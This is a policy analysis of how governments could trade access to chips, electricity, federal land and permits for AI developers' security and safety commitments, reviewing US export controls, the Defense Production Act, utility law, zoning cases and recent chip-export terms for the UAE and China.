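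A government can work out the break-even cost of a security requirement even without a reliable price for earlier access. In the 100 MW example, the developer would accept a requirement if its full cost was under $399 million, or about $4 million per megawatt. That is about 15% of what Abilene cost to build per megawatt. If the two sides split the gain equally, the requirement could add only about 7 or 8% to the construction cost.

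Lost output could easily cost more than construction. If a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to the value of the site, a 1% fall in revenue should cost about $170 million. Security rules that reduced the site's useful output by about 2.3% would then use up all $399 million, even if construction were free. A rule that makes engineers wait for approval before they run new code could reduce output by that much.

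RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running finished models, not training them, that developers could build now with proven technology. Its limited connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for most uses, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Requiring SL5 at an ordinary commercial site would probably be asking for more than early power is worth. A government could instead ask for a lower level of security, or for a small SL5 section within a larger campus.

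Security is simpler and more cost-effective when developers build it in from the start, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. That is often also when they need permits and a grid connection. Some security work takes longer than any single project, though. Thiergart and colleagues say that security features inside AI chips take years to develop, and they are aiming for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

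Strong security is a burden partly because a developer that spends heavily on it may fall behind rivals that don't. IFP has proposed that the federal government offer faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for strong security, so that investing in security makes commercial sense. If every leading developer accepts the same terms, each loses less ground to the others, so the first to sign will want to know whether its rivals have to accept them too.

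### Why a delay can cost more than a test

An outside test probably costs a developer more through delay than through the fee. Suppose the fee is $5 million and a new model would earn $50 million a week in extra profit. If the test delays the release by four weeks, it costs the developer $205 million, of which $200 million is lost profit. These numbers are also invented, but the fee would exceed the lost profit only if the delay were very short or the model earned very little.

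The developer may never recover the revenue lost in those four weeks. A new model earns the most before a better one replaces it, and if the next model still comes out on schedule, the delay shortens that period. The developer might also lose customers to a rival that releases first.

A delay to training can be even more expensive if it leaves chips idle. An owner whose data center opens three months late can often buy its chips later too, and loses $178 million in the Carnegie model. If the owner instead has to switch off running chips for three months, it loses nearly $600 million in revenue and saves little on electricity. Two months of idle chips would cancel out the $399 million gain. A developer could limit the loss by using the chips to serve customers while training stops, but then the pause would apply only to training.

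Testing commitments also cover a company's models everywhere, while an early connection helps at only one site. If the developer releases three models a year and each test delays a release by four weeks, it loses $615 million in the first year, and it gets the $399 million only once. An early grid connection for one 100 MW site is not enough to obtain a testing commitment, though it might be enough to secure the site itself.

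A government can ask for much more testing if the tests don't delay releases. Outside testers could start on an early version of the model while the developer finishes its own checks, and the agreement could set a deadline for their report. If they finish before the developer is ready to release, the developer gives up little more than the fee and the staff time needed to support the test. A serious finding would still delay the release, so the developer will care a great deal about who decides whether it goes ahead.

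## What the law lets each government ask in return

A developer might accept safety terms that cost it up to $399 million in exchange for an early grid connection, but the utility probably has no right to ask for them. Legislatures grant power over an input for a purpose, such as keeping weapons technology from rivals or keeping electricity affordable, and courts can strike down a condition that doesn't serve that purpose. In the United States, the purposes behind export licensing and federal leasing are broad enough to cover some promises about model safety, but those behind grid rules and zoning mostly aren't.

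### Chips that leave the country

Under the export control statute, the Commerce Department must require licenses for exports of controlled goods and for later transfers of those goods abroad. The department can demand information from American and foreign companies, bind them with license conditions, and suspend or revoke a license. An American developer that wants to ship chips to a foreign campus might therefore have to protect the model weights it stores there and let inspectors count the chips. If it violated those conditions, Commerce could revoke the license or refuse to license the next shipment.

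The conditions have to serve the statute's national security and foreign policy aims. One stated aim is to protect American technological advances from unauthorized transfer to foreigners, so a condition about securing model weights fits well. Outside tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers also clearly relate to national security. A promise to study AI's effect on jobs would be harder to defend. Courts seldom examine these links because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that a condition is unconstitutional.

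Commerce can't sell licenses, because the U.S. Code forbids any fee for considering an application. A safety condition can cost a developer a lot of money without being a fee. The statute also requires Commerce to assess whether a comparable foreign product would make a refusal pointless. The availability of alternatives likewise limits what a developer would pay for a license.

These powers don't cover an ordinary domestic sale. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing related technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

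### When the model is the export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same powers on AI models instead of chips. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm article, describes what happened. On June 2 a presidential order set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, citing reports that users could override the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off worldwide. It then worked with officials on their concerns instead of suing, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

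Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that Congress never explicitly authorized such a system.

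The legal basis is open to challenge. Someone who sends questions to a model on Anthropic's servers never receives its weights or code, so it's unclear whether Anthropic has "released" any technology to that person. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, has sued.

If courts uphold the export-control power, a government that wants a safety commitment may not need to use its control over chips, electricity or land. It can threaten to restrict the model's release, which is worth more to a developer than a few months' head start at one site. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the voluntary framework. If courts reject the power, control over those inputs will matter more.

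### Chips sold at home

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, could in theory fill the gap in export law. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* section lets the president make a company fill orders for national defense before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Read literally, this allocation power would let him direct Nvidia's chips first to developers that protect their model weights.

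To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, which he could probably do given the chip shortage of 2026. He must also find that the military's needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That is harder, because the military needs far fewer AI chips than commercial developers do and could probably get them by placing priority orders. He would have to argue that frontier developers' own work is a defense need.

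Courts have rarely had to define the limits of the allocation power. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), cites research by the former judge James Baker showing that presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminum and copper. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, suggests that allocation might be better kept for an emergency. An order to Nvidia could redirect its existing chips but couldn't make TSMC produce more in Taiwan.

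A president could also use the Act to weaken safety. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government if it only wants Anthropic to drop those restrictions from its contract. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because it looks more like a demand for a new product. He adds that Hegseth doesn't need to win in court if the threat is credible enough to change what Anthropic does. The same would be true of a president who threatened to allocate chips.

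The Act may also be about to expire. Most of it lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it for a year, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026. The president signed the stopgap on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A bill to renew the Act for five years would limit the president's use of these powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

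If the rest of the Act lapsed, a 1975 law would keep in force a separate clause that lets the president allocate equipment to maximize domestic energy supplies. He could perhaps use it to decide who gets scarce gas turbines or transformers. He would have to find that the equipment is scarce and essential, and that the energy project couldn't reasonably go ahead otherwise. But this clause lacks the phrase "upon such conditions", and a promise about testing AI models would not increase the energy supply.

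The Act also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used that power to order developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, but his successor rescinded the order. The power doesn't depend on any shortage and gives the developer nothing in return. An article in Lawfare objects that Congress intended it for a much smaller role than governing frontier models. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the Act among the most promising existing powers, but concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

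### The government as landlord

The federal government can bargain as an owner over the use of its own land. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes Army leases that let a company build and run a data center on a base for up to 50 years. The statute that authorizes these leases lets the military set terms it considers good for national defense or the public interest. The Energy Department leases land under separate statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act, and has sought data center developers for four of its sites.

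That wording allows for safety terms. A lease could require the developer to meet a particular security standard for model weights and to allow outside tests of the models it trains on the site. The Army's leases already let officials inspect the property, but that right may not extend to examining what the computers are doing, so the lease would have to add it. The lease could also bind a tenant like OpenAI by requiring every company that runs models in the building to sign the same terms.

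Terms that reach beyond the site are legally riskier. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded program. That case was about grants and speech, so it doesn't settle what a lease can contain. But a developer could make a similar argument against a clause that dictated how all its models answer questions. A clause about locks, staff vetting and network connections in the leased building would be much safer.

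The government has to negotiate most of its terms before it signs. Once it has signed a 50-year lease, it can enforce the terms in it but can't add a new testing rule if models become more dangerous. A lease could deal with this by requiring the tenant to meet a security standard as it is updated, though a developer would probably want a limit on the cost.

What a government can ask for also depends on whether developers can build faster on federal land than on private land. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, a proposal from a research group that wants strict limits on data centers, notes that federal facilities are generally immune from state permits unless Congress says otherwise. A private data center on federal land might not share that immunity. Doran and colleagues report that the Army's leases require tenants to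 obey state and local law. They also list environmental reviews and consultation with communities and tribes, and warn that building on federal land might take too long for the industry. If it does, a developer has little reason to accept safety terms that a private landlord wouldn't ask for.

Congress could pass a law attaching safety conditions to the use of federal land, since the Constitution gives it broad power over federal property. The government can also set terms as a customer. Doran and colleagues say that government contracts already tend to include security controls, incident reporting and audit rights, which resemble several of the safety commitments a government might want. Those terms usually cover only the work done for the government.

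### Why a utility can't ask about the model

A US utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, state law requires it to serve any customer there who applies and meets its published terms. This duty to serve has exceptions, but they all concern the supply of electricity or payment for it. A utility can ask for a deposit, make a large customer wait until the wires can carry the load, or disconnect someone whose equipment endangers the network. A utility that turned away a data center because it distrusted the AI models run there would probably break the law.

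The Federal Power Act also forbids utilities under FERC's authority to give any customer an undue preference in interstate transmission or wholesale sales. Utilities can treat customers differently if the customers differ in ways that matter to the service. A data center that agrees to cut its use at peak times puts less strain on the grid, so an operator can justify connecting it sooner. Letting outsiders test a tenant's models doesn't change the data center's electricity use, so it doesn't provide the same justification.

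FERC probably can't make model safety a condition either. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" was not a general license to promote the public welfare, but had to be read in light of the law's purpose, which was plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as a utility's costs. FERC would struggle to justify using its power over utilities for AI safety if it can't use that power to fight employment discrimination in general.

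The terms now under discussion all concern cost and reliability. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed rules for connecting users of 20 MW or more, including standard deposits for grid studies and a requirement that new users pay the full cost of network upgrades, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC's stated aim was to connect large users in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner", as quoted in the Troutman Energy Report. Its June 2026 orders to the six regional grid operators cover studies, costs, flexible demand and power plants built beside data centers, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*. In Wisconsin, Microsoft is disputing service agreements that it says fail to protect other customers from the costs, Howland (2026) reports in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*.

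FERC has been cautious even about these subjects. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* notes that regulating large users requires local, state and federal bodies. States could have challenged a national rule. FERC instead sent separate orders to the six grid operators it already regulated, an approach that Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) predicts will stand up better in court. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* says FERC left utilities outside those operators' regions for later. Given this caution about its authority over grid connections, FERC is unlikely to start regulating AI models.

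A grid regulator could probably justify some rules on cybersecurity. If hackers suddenly shut down a gigawatt of computers, they could destabilize the grid, so the grid operator has good reason to ask how the site protects its power and cooling controls. Such rules might make the whole site a little safer, but they wouldn't require the developer to protect its model weights.

A state legislature could change the duty to serve, for instance by requiring large AI customers to show that they comply with a state safety law before a utility connects them. Developers might then build elsewhere, or sue, arguing that federal law or the First Amendment overrides the state law. Under existing law, a state wouldn't have much more room to set safety conditions on developers that generate power on site, because its air regulator judges a gas plant by its emissions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which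 supplied xAI in Memphis, comes closer to giving the federal government leverage because the president appoints its board. But its statute is about developing the region and selling cheap power, so Congress would probably have to amend it before the board could bargain over model safety.

### What a county can ask for

Counties and towns get their zoning powers from their state. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia siting rules and local moratoriums for AI data centers* explains that a Virginia county has only the powers the state expressly grants. If the zoning code allows data centers "by right", the county must approve any project that meets its written standards and has almost nothing to bargain with. If the code requires a special exception, the county board holds a public hearing and can attach conditions. Loudoun County, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, switched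 from by-right approval to special exceptions in 2025.

Those conditions have to be about land use, such as noise, traffic or water. A Virginia developer can also volunteer terms when it asks a county to rezone land, but those terms must be reasonably related to the project. A promise to let outsiders test an AI model might therefore be invalid even if the developer offered it freely.

The U.S. Constitution limits what a local government can demand for a permit, though the main cases involve much smaller buildings than data centers. In *Nollan* (1987), a California agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court ruled that such a demand must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city asked the owner of a plumbing store for land for a bicycle path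 and flood protection. The Court added that a demand must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. It later extended both tests to demands for money. In *Sheetz* (2024), a case about a $23,420 traffic fee for a manufactured home, it ruled that the tests apply even when the legislature sets the fee.

A county can therefore charge a data center for the road its trucks wear out. It could hardly make the developer pay $50 million into a fund for AI safety tests, because training a dangerous model there does the county no more harm than training it in another state would.

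A promise to test models is slightly different, because *Nollan* and *Dolan* protect property and a developer that agrees to a test gives the county neither land nor money. The county would still need authority from the state, which zoning law is unlikely to provide. If the county also wanted its inspectors to enter the building, *Nollan* and *Dolan* could apply again. Courts accept ordinary health and safety inspections, but an inspection of model weights would be hard to present as one.

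A moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects, gives a county more power to delay developers but little more to bargain with. Developers can challenge a moratorium on the ground that the county lacked the authority to impose it. Loudoun County concluded in 2024 that it lacked this authority, because Virginia law requires a decision on the merits of each application. The state legislature could impose a moratorium, but a 2026 bill to do so did not pass.

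A developer can also claim a vested right to build under the old rules. One company had spent more than $700,000 on a campus in Henrico County before the county changed its rules, and no Virginia appeals court has decided whether spending like that is enough to establish the right. Developers would have a harder time arguing that a temporary ban takes the owner's property, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

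Even a lawful moratorium would be awkward to trade for a safety commitment. If a county lifted it only for a developer that promised to test its models, the county would have to explain why that developer's building was a better use of land than a rival's identical one.

Many unlawful conditions never reach a court, though. A developer that would lose $178 million from a three-month delay might sign a legally dubious promise instead of suing. But it would have a good argument for ignoring the promise once the data center was running.

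### A state that directs its own utilities

The United Arab Emirates has few of these divisions. Abu Dhabi's government controls the emirate's main electricity companies and can decide how to use its land. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, the company behind the Stargate campus there. The rulers could tell a utility to connect only data centers whose tenants meet a security standard, and a developer would have little chance of overturning that decision in court.

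The Emirates also have something valuable to offer, as their first place in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking suggests. But a government that has invested in the project loses money when it refuses or delays a connection, and the Emirates are competing to attract AI companies. They also depend on the United States for chips, so Washington can set its own conditions for the same campus.

### What happens when power is scarcer than chips

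| Input | Authority | Conditions it can probably set | Does the permission recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped abroad | Commerce Department | Weight security, inspections, reports; perhaps tests for national security risks | Yes, with new shipments |
| Chips sold in the US | The president | Possibly weight security, after findings of scarcity; largely untested | While an allocation order lasts |
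| Federal land | Army, Energy Department | On-site security and inspections; perhaps tests of models trained there | At signing and renewal |
| US grid connection | Utilities, state regulators, FERC | Deposits, upgrade costs, lower use at peak times | Usually once, and again for expansions |
| On-site power | State air regulators | Limits on emissions | Often, when permits need renewal |
| Local permits | Counties and towns | Noise, water, traffic and design | Usually once, and again for expansions |
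| Power and land in the UAE | The government and its companies | Almost anything a developer will accept | As often as the government chooses |

When chips are scarce, a developer that wants to build abroad must deal with one national agency that can ask about security. The developer must also return for each new generation of chips, so the agency can update its terms and punish a broken promise. A utility has much less power once it has connected a site, because its duty to serve prevents it from cutting off a paying customer over an unrelated promise. A government that wants safety work in return for a connection should therefore have the developer finish it before the power comes on, or commit to it in a separate contract with penalties.

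If power becomes scarcer than chips, utilities, states and counties will control the scarce input instead of national officials. They can delay a project but mostly can't ask about its models, and the officials who understand model safety don't control the grid connection. The federal government could try to bring the parties together, for example by helping a state pay for a substation if the developer signs a federal security agreement, but the state and the utility would each have to agree.

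When several authorities can each make demands, the total can also exceed what the developer gains. Suppose an early connection is worth $399 million to the developer, the utility wants $200 million for grid upgrades and the county wants $100 million for roads and water. The developer would then accept a safety commitment only if it cost less than $99 million. If the state also asks for $120 million to protect other customers from higher bills, the demands total $420 million and the developer turns down the early connection, even though it might have accepted any one of the demands alone. The local authorities will usually ask first, because the developer needs their permission and their residents bear the costs.

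The federal government keeps some leverage when electricity is scarce in the United States, because a developer then has more reason to seek an export license for a foreign site or a lease on federal land that comes with electricity. The government can attach safety terms to either. It loses that leverage if the developer finds a utility with spare power and a county that allows data centers without special approval.

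## Terms governments have attached to chip exports

The United States has used export licenses to get security measures, investment and money in return for AI chips. It has obtained very little on AI model safety, and most of the terms bind foreign buyers rather than the American companies that train the leading models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licenses, has changed its terms several times since January 2025.

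### A security standard that never took effect

Five days before President Biden left office, BIS published its broadest set of terms, the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world, with exemptions for eighteen close allies. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended to let buyers have large clusters of chips if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations."

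Elsewhere, a company could apply to become a validated end user. Once BIS approves it, the company no longer needs a license for each shipment. The rule split this program in two, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. One version was for companies from the United States and its close allies, including American companies building abroad, and the other covered a single country. Both set baseline security requirements for data centers. An American company approved under the first version would also have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

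Small buyers could avoid most of these terms. The rule let each buyer get up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without accepting the security terms. That is about 1,700 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, and a frontier developer needs far more.

The security obligations were due to start on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allied governments. So the government got nothing from the rule, and nobody found out whether the big cloud companies would have met the standard or built less abroad.

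A chip shortage probably wouldn't have kept the export limits in place. The government's leverage came from American control over the chips, which it had whether or not they were scarce. In early 2025, developers worried more about electricity than about chips, and building abroad was one way to get it. That made export approval valuable to them, but also gave them a reason to lobby against the limits.

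Since 2023, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The administration's decision to drop the Diffusion Rule made it less clear that this requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS confirmed only on May 31, 2026 that the requirement remained in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

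### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The Emirates had money, land and electricity but needed an American license to get advanced chips. In December 2023 the chief executive of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. The two companies signed a binding agreement that assured the American and Emirati governments they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. They haven't published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsibly" requires any particular test.

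President Trump's terms put more weight on investment. When he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5 GW AI campus there. The Commerce Department said the Emirates would in return fund American data centers at least as large and powerful as the Emirati ones, and tighten their rules against diverting American technology.

Commerce approved the chips in installments. Microsoft said in November 2025 that Commerce had licensed it in September to ship Nvidia GB300s to the Emirates, equivalent to 60,400 of the much older A100s. Later in November, Commerce approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. At Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would need about 105 MW, roughly a tenth of the first gigawatt planned for G42's Stargate campus. G42 would therefore need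 more licenses, which Commerce could refuse if G42 broke its promises.

The Emirates were held back mainly by a lack of chips, so Washington had a lot to offer. But American companies were short of power at home and wanted the Emirati sites, which made it harder for Washington to refuse the exports.

### H200s for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Before then, BIS had presumed that it would deny such applications. It now considers them case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if the exporter meets certain conditions:

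- The sale must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips for American use.
- The processing power sold to China must be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must describe the site's physical security and list any remote users from China and certain other countries.
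- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

The laboratory tests the chips to confirm that they are no faster than the application states, but nobody tests the AI models that Chinese companies train on them. The clause about weights is meant to keep models from military users and other barred parties. BIS asks only for a description of physical security, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have set a minimum standard.

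The government also wanted money from the sales. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports a 25% tariff on them. BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first pass through the US, where the government can tax them. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per H200. If the tariff applied to that price, a million chips would bring in about $6.75 billion.

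Sources disagree on how many chips the cap allows. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s, three-quarters of them for use in the United States. A cap of half those American sales would be about 790,000 chips, and IFP thinks the true limit is unlikely to exceed a million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the limit as high as two million. IFP's figure is easier to check because IFP shows its calculation, though Nvidia doesn't publish sales by chip model.

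Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, but Beijing was slow to approve the imports. Nvidia made about 250,000, then stopped production in early March while it waited for Chinese approval. Later that month, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had received approval and was restarting production. The terms Washington attaches to exports are of little use if the buyer's own government won't let the chips in.

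### Can an exporter promise that Americans lose nothing?

CNAS doubts that any company, including Nvidia, can honestly certify that sending AI chips to China won't reduce what Americans get, because all AI chips draw on the same limited supply of wafers, memory and packaging.

IFP reaches a similar conclusion for new chips but not for those already in stock. In late 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, and selling a finished chip uses no factory capacity. American demand for them also looked weak, as combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

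But demand for rented H200s was high at the same time, and their median price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. A shortage of power might explain why companies wanted to rent H200s but not buy them. An H200 draws about 700 watts, so by Epoch AI's multiplier the unsold stock would have needed about 1.2 GW, as much as the Abilene campus. A company with that much power would rather use it for Blackwells, which do more computation per watt.

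IFP points out that the sales would still break BIS's terms if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the Chinese price. That price was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American online sellers charged, although large customers negotiate discounts. BIS can find out whether such a customer existed only by asking Nvidia for its private offers and orders.

The case against new production is much stronger. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same kind. If memory makers can't produce any more, every 100,000 H200s take the memory for

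100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s.

Those B200s would have about 1.7 times the processing power of the H200s, so the United States would lose more compute than China gained. Nvidia decided in March to move the H200's factory capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which supports IFP's argument by showing that the company can switch production between the two.

The 1.7 figure is an upper limit, as IFP acknowledges, because it assumes that the supply of memory is completely fixed. It also compares chips rather than compute in use. If the American buyer has no power for its B200s, as Amazon didn't at some sites in 2026, the United States loses no usable compute that quarter. A developer that was waiting for chips, as OpenAI was, does lose compute.

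So CNAS is mostly right about chips made after January 2026, but too sweeping about the older stock. Its objection also points to a problem with asking for supply priority at all, because a promise that exporters can easily keep when factories have spare capacity gives Americans little they wouldn't have had anyway. The promise becomes valuable in a shortage, but exporters can then hardly keep it without giving up new production for China altogether.

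Enforcement is difficult too, because Nvidia knows its own orders but not what TSMC would do with freed capacity. IFP therefore recommends that BIS direct some of its questions to TSMC and the memory makers. BIS has promised to check the certifications routinely, but its rule doesn't specify how to decide whether a sale has diverted supply.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese developer that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this route, Introl reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to a BIS press release (2026).

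Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Linked sites count together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of them. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

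Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, or they risk losing access to future chips. This threat is strong in a shortage because the owner of an older data center will soon need new chips and has no good substitute for Nvidia's. But the owner can also comply by finding other tenants, which is easier when compute is scarce.

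BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt there if the exporter files certain reports. In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

BIS justifies the restrictions partly by the danger that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Developers run safety tests for the same dangers. But BIS didn't offer Chinese companies a license in return for letting outsiders test their models. It reviews applications case by case, so it could make that offer later.

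### How much Chinese developers depend on American chips

Chinese companies have far too few domestic chips. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, equivalent to under 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

That percentage looks a little low, though China is far behind on all of these estimates. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers, so 750,000 chips like the 910C would equal about 570,000 H200s. JPMorgan expected the industry to ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026. If the average one were about as powerful as an H200, Huawei's output would be 3.5% of that total. IFP's estimate is lower. It calculates that a million H200s would be about four times what China could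 make in 2026, which implies Chinese production equal to only about 250,000 H200s.

Data centers show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the limiting factor there. Some of the work can be done without American hardware, though. In December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported.

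Training new models is probably harder to move to domestic chips. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a company that wants softer rules has a reason to exaggerate the harm, but the claim is consistent with the figures on chip supply.

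A developer facing a delay of six months per model would presumably accept demanding terms to avoid it. The United States has hardly tried to obtain such terms, because its main aim is to slow Chinese developers down. It would also struggle to enforce a deal. CNAS (2025) calls chips "a one-off input", unlike electricity, which a utility can still control after connecting a customer. Washington can't switch off an H200 in Shanghai if its owner refuses a safety test. It can refuse the next shipment or cut off access to chips rented in another country, so it has more leverage over a company that rents abroad than over one that has already taken delivery.

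### What Congress may add

Congress is close to tightening the terms through the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers were already moving to add three measures on exports to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. As of December 4, the bill was not yet law and its final text was still to come.

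The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time, the president couldn't offer Chinese companies those chips in return for anything, including safety tests.

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March, would affect friendly countries too. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be a location signal or just periodic audits of the site. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive.

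Location checks would help a government enforce other terms, because it can't inspect a data center without knowing where the chips are. The checks wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing.

### What kinds of terms the government got

| Case | Security | Money | Investment | Supply priority | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Data center standard; control on exported weights | None | None | Half of a US company's compute kept at home | None |
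| UAE licenses, 2024–25 | Protection against diversion; reports | None | Funding for US data centers | None | A general promise of responsible AI |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | Customer checks; limits on sharing weights | 25% tariff | None | US orders first; 50% cap | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Customer checks; licenses for large Chinese tenants | None | None | None | None |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Location checks or audits | None | None | None | None |

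Almost everything the government asked for under "security" is meant to keep chips and models away from China or from military users. Some of it would also protect a frontier developer's weights from theft, which makes it a safety commitment in the broad sense. The last column is for promises about how a model behaves, such as outside tests before release or reports of serious incidents. Its only entry is the agreement between Microsoft and G42, whose public wording is too vague to be much of a commitment.

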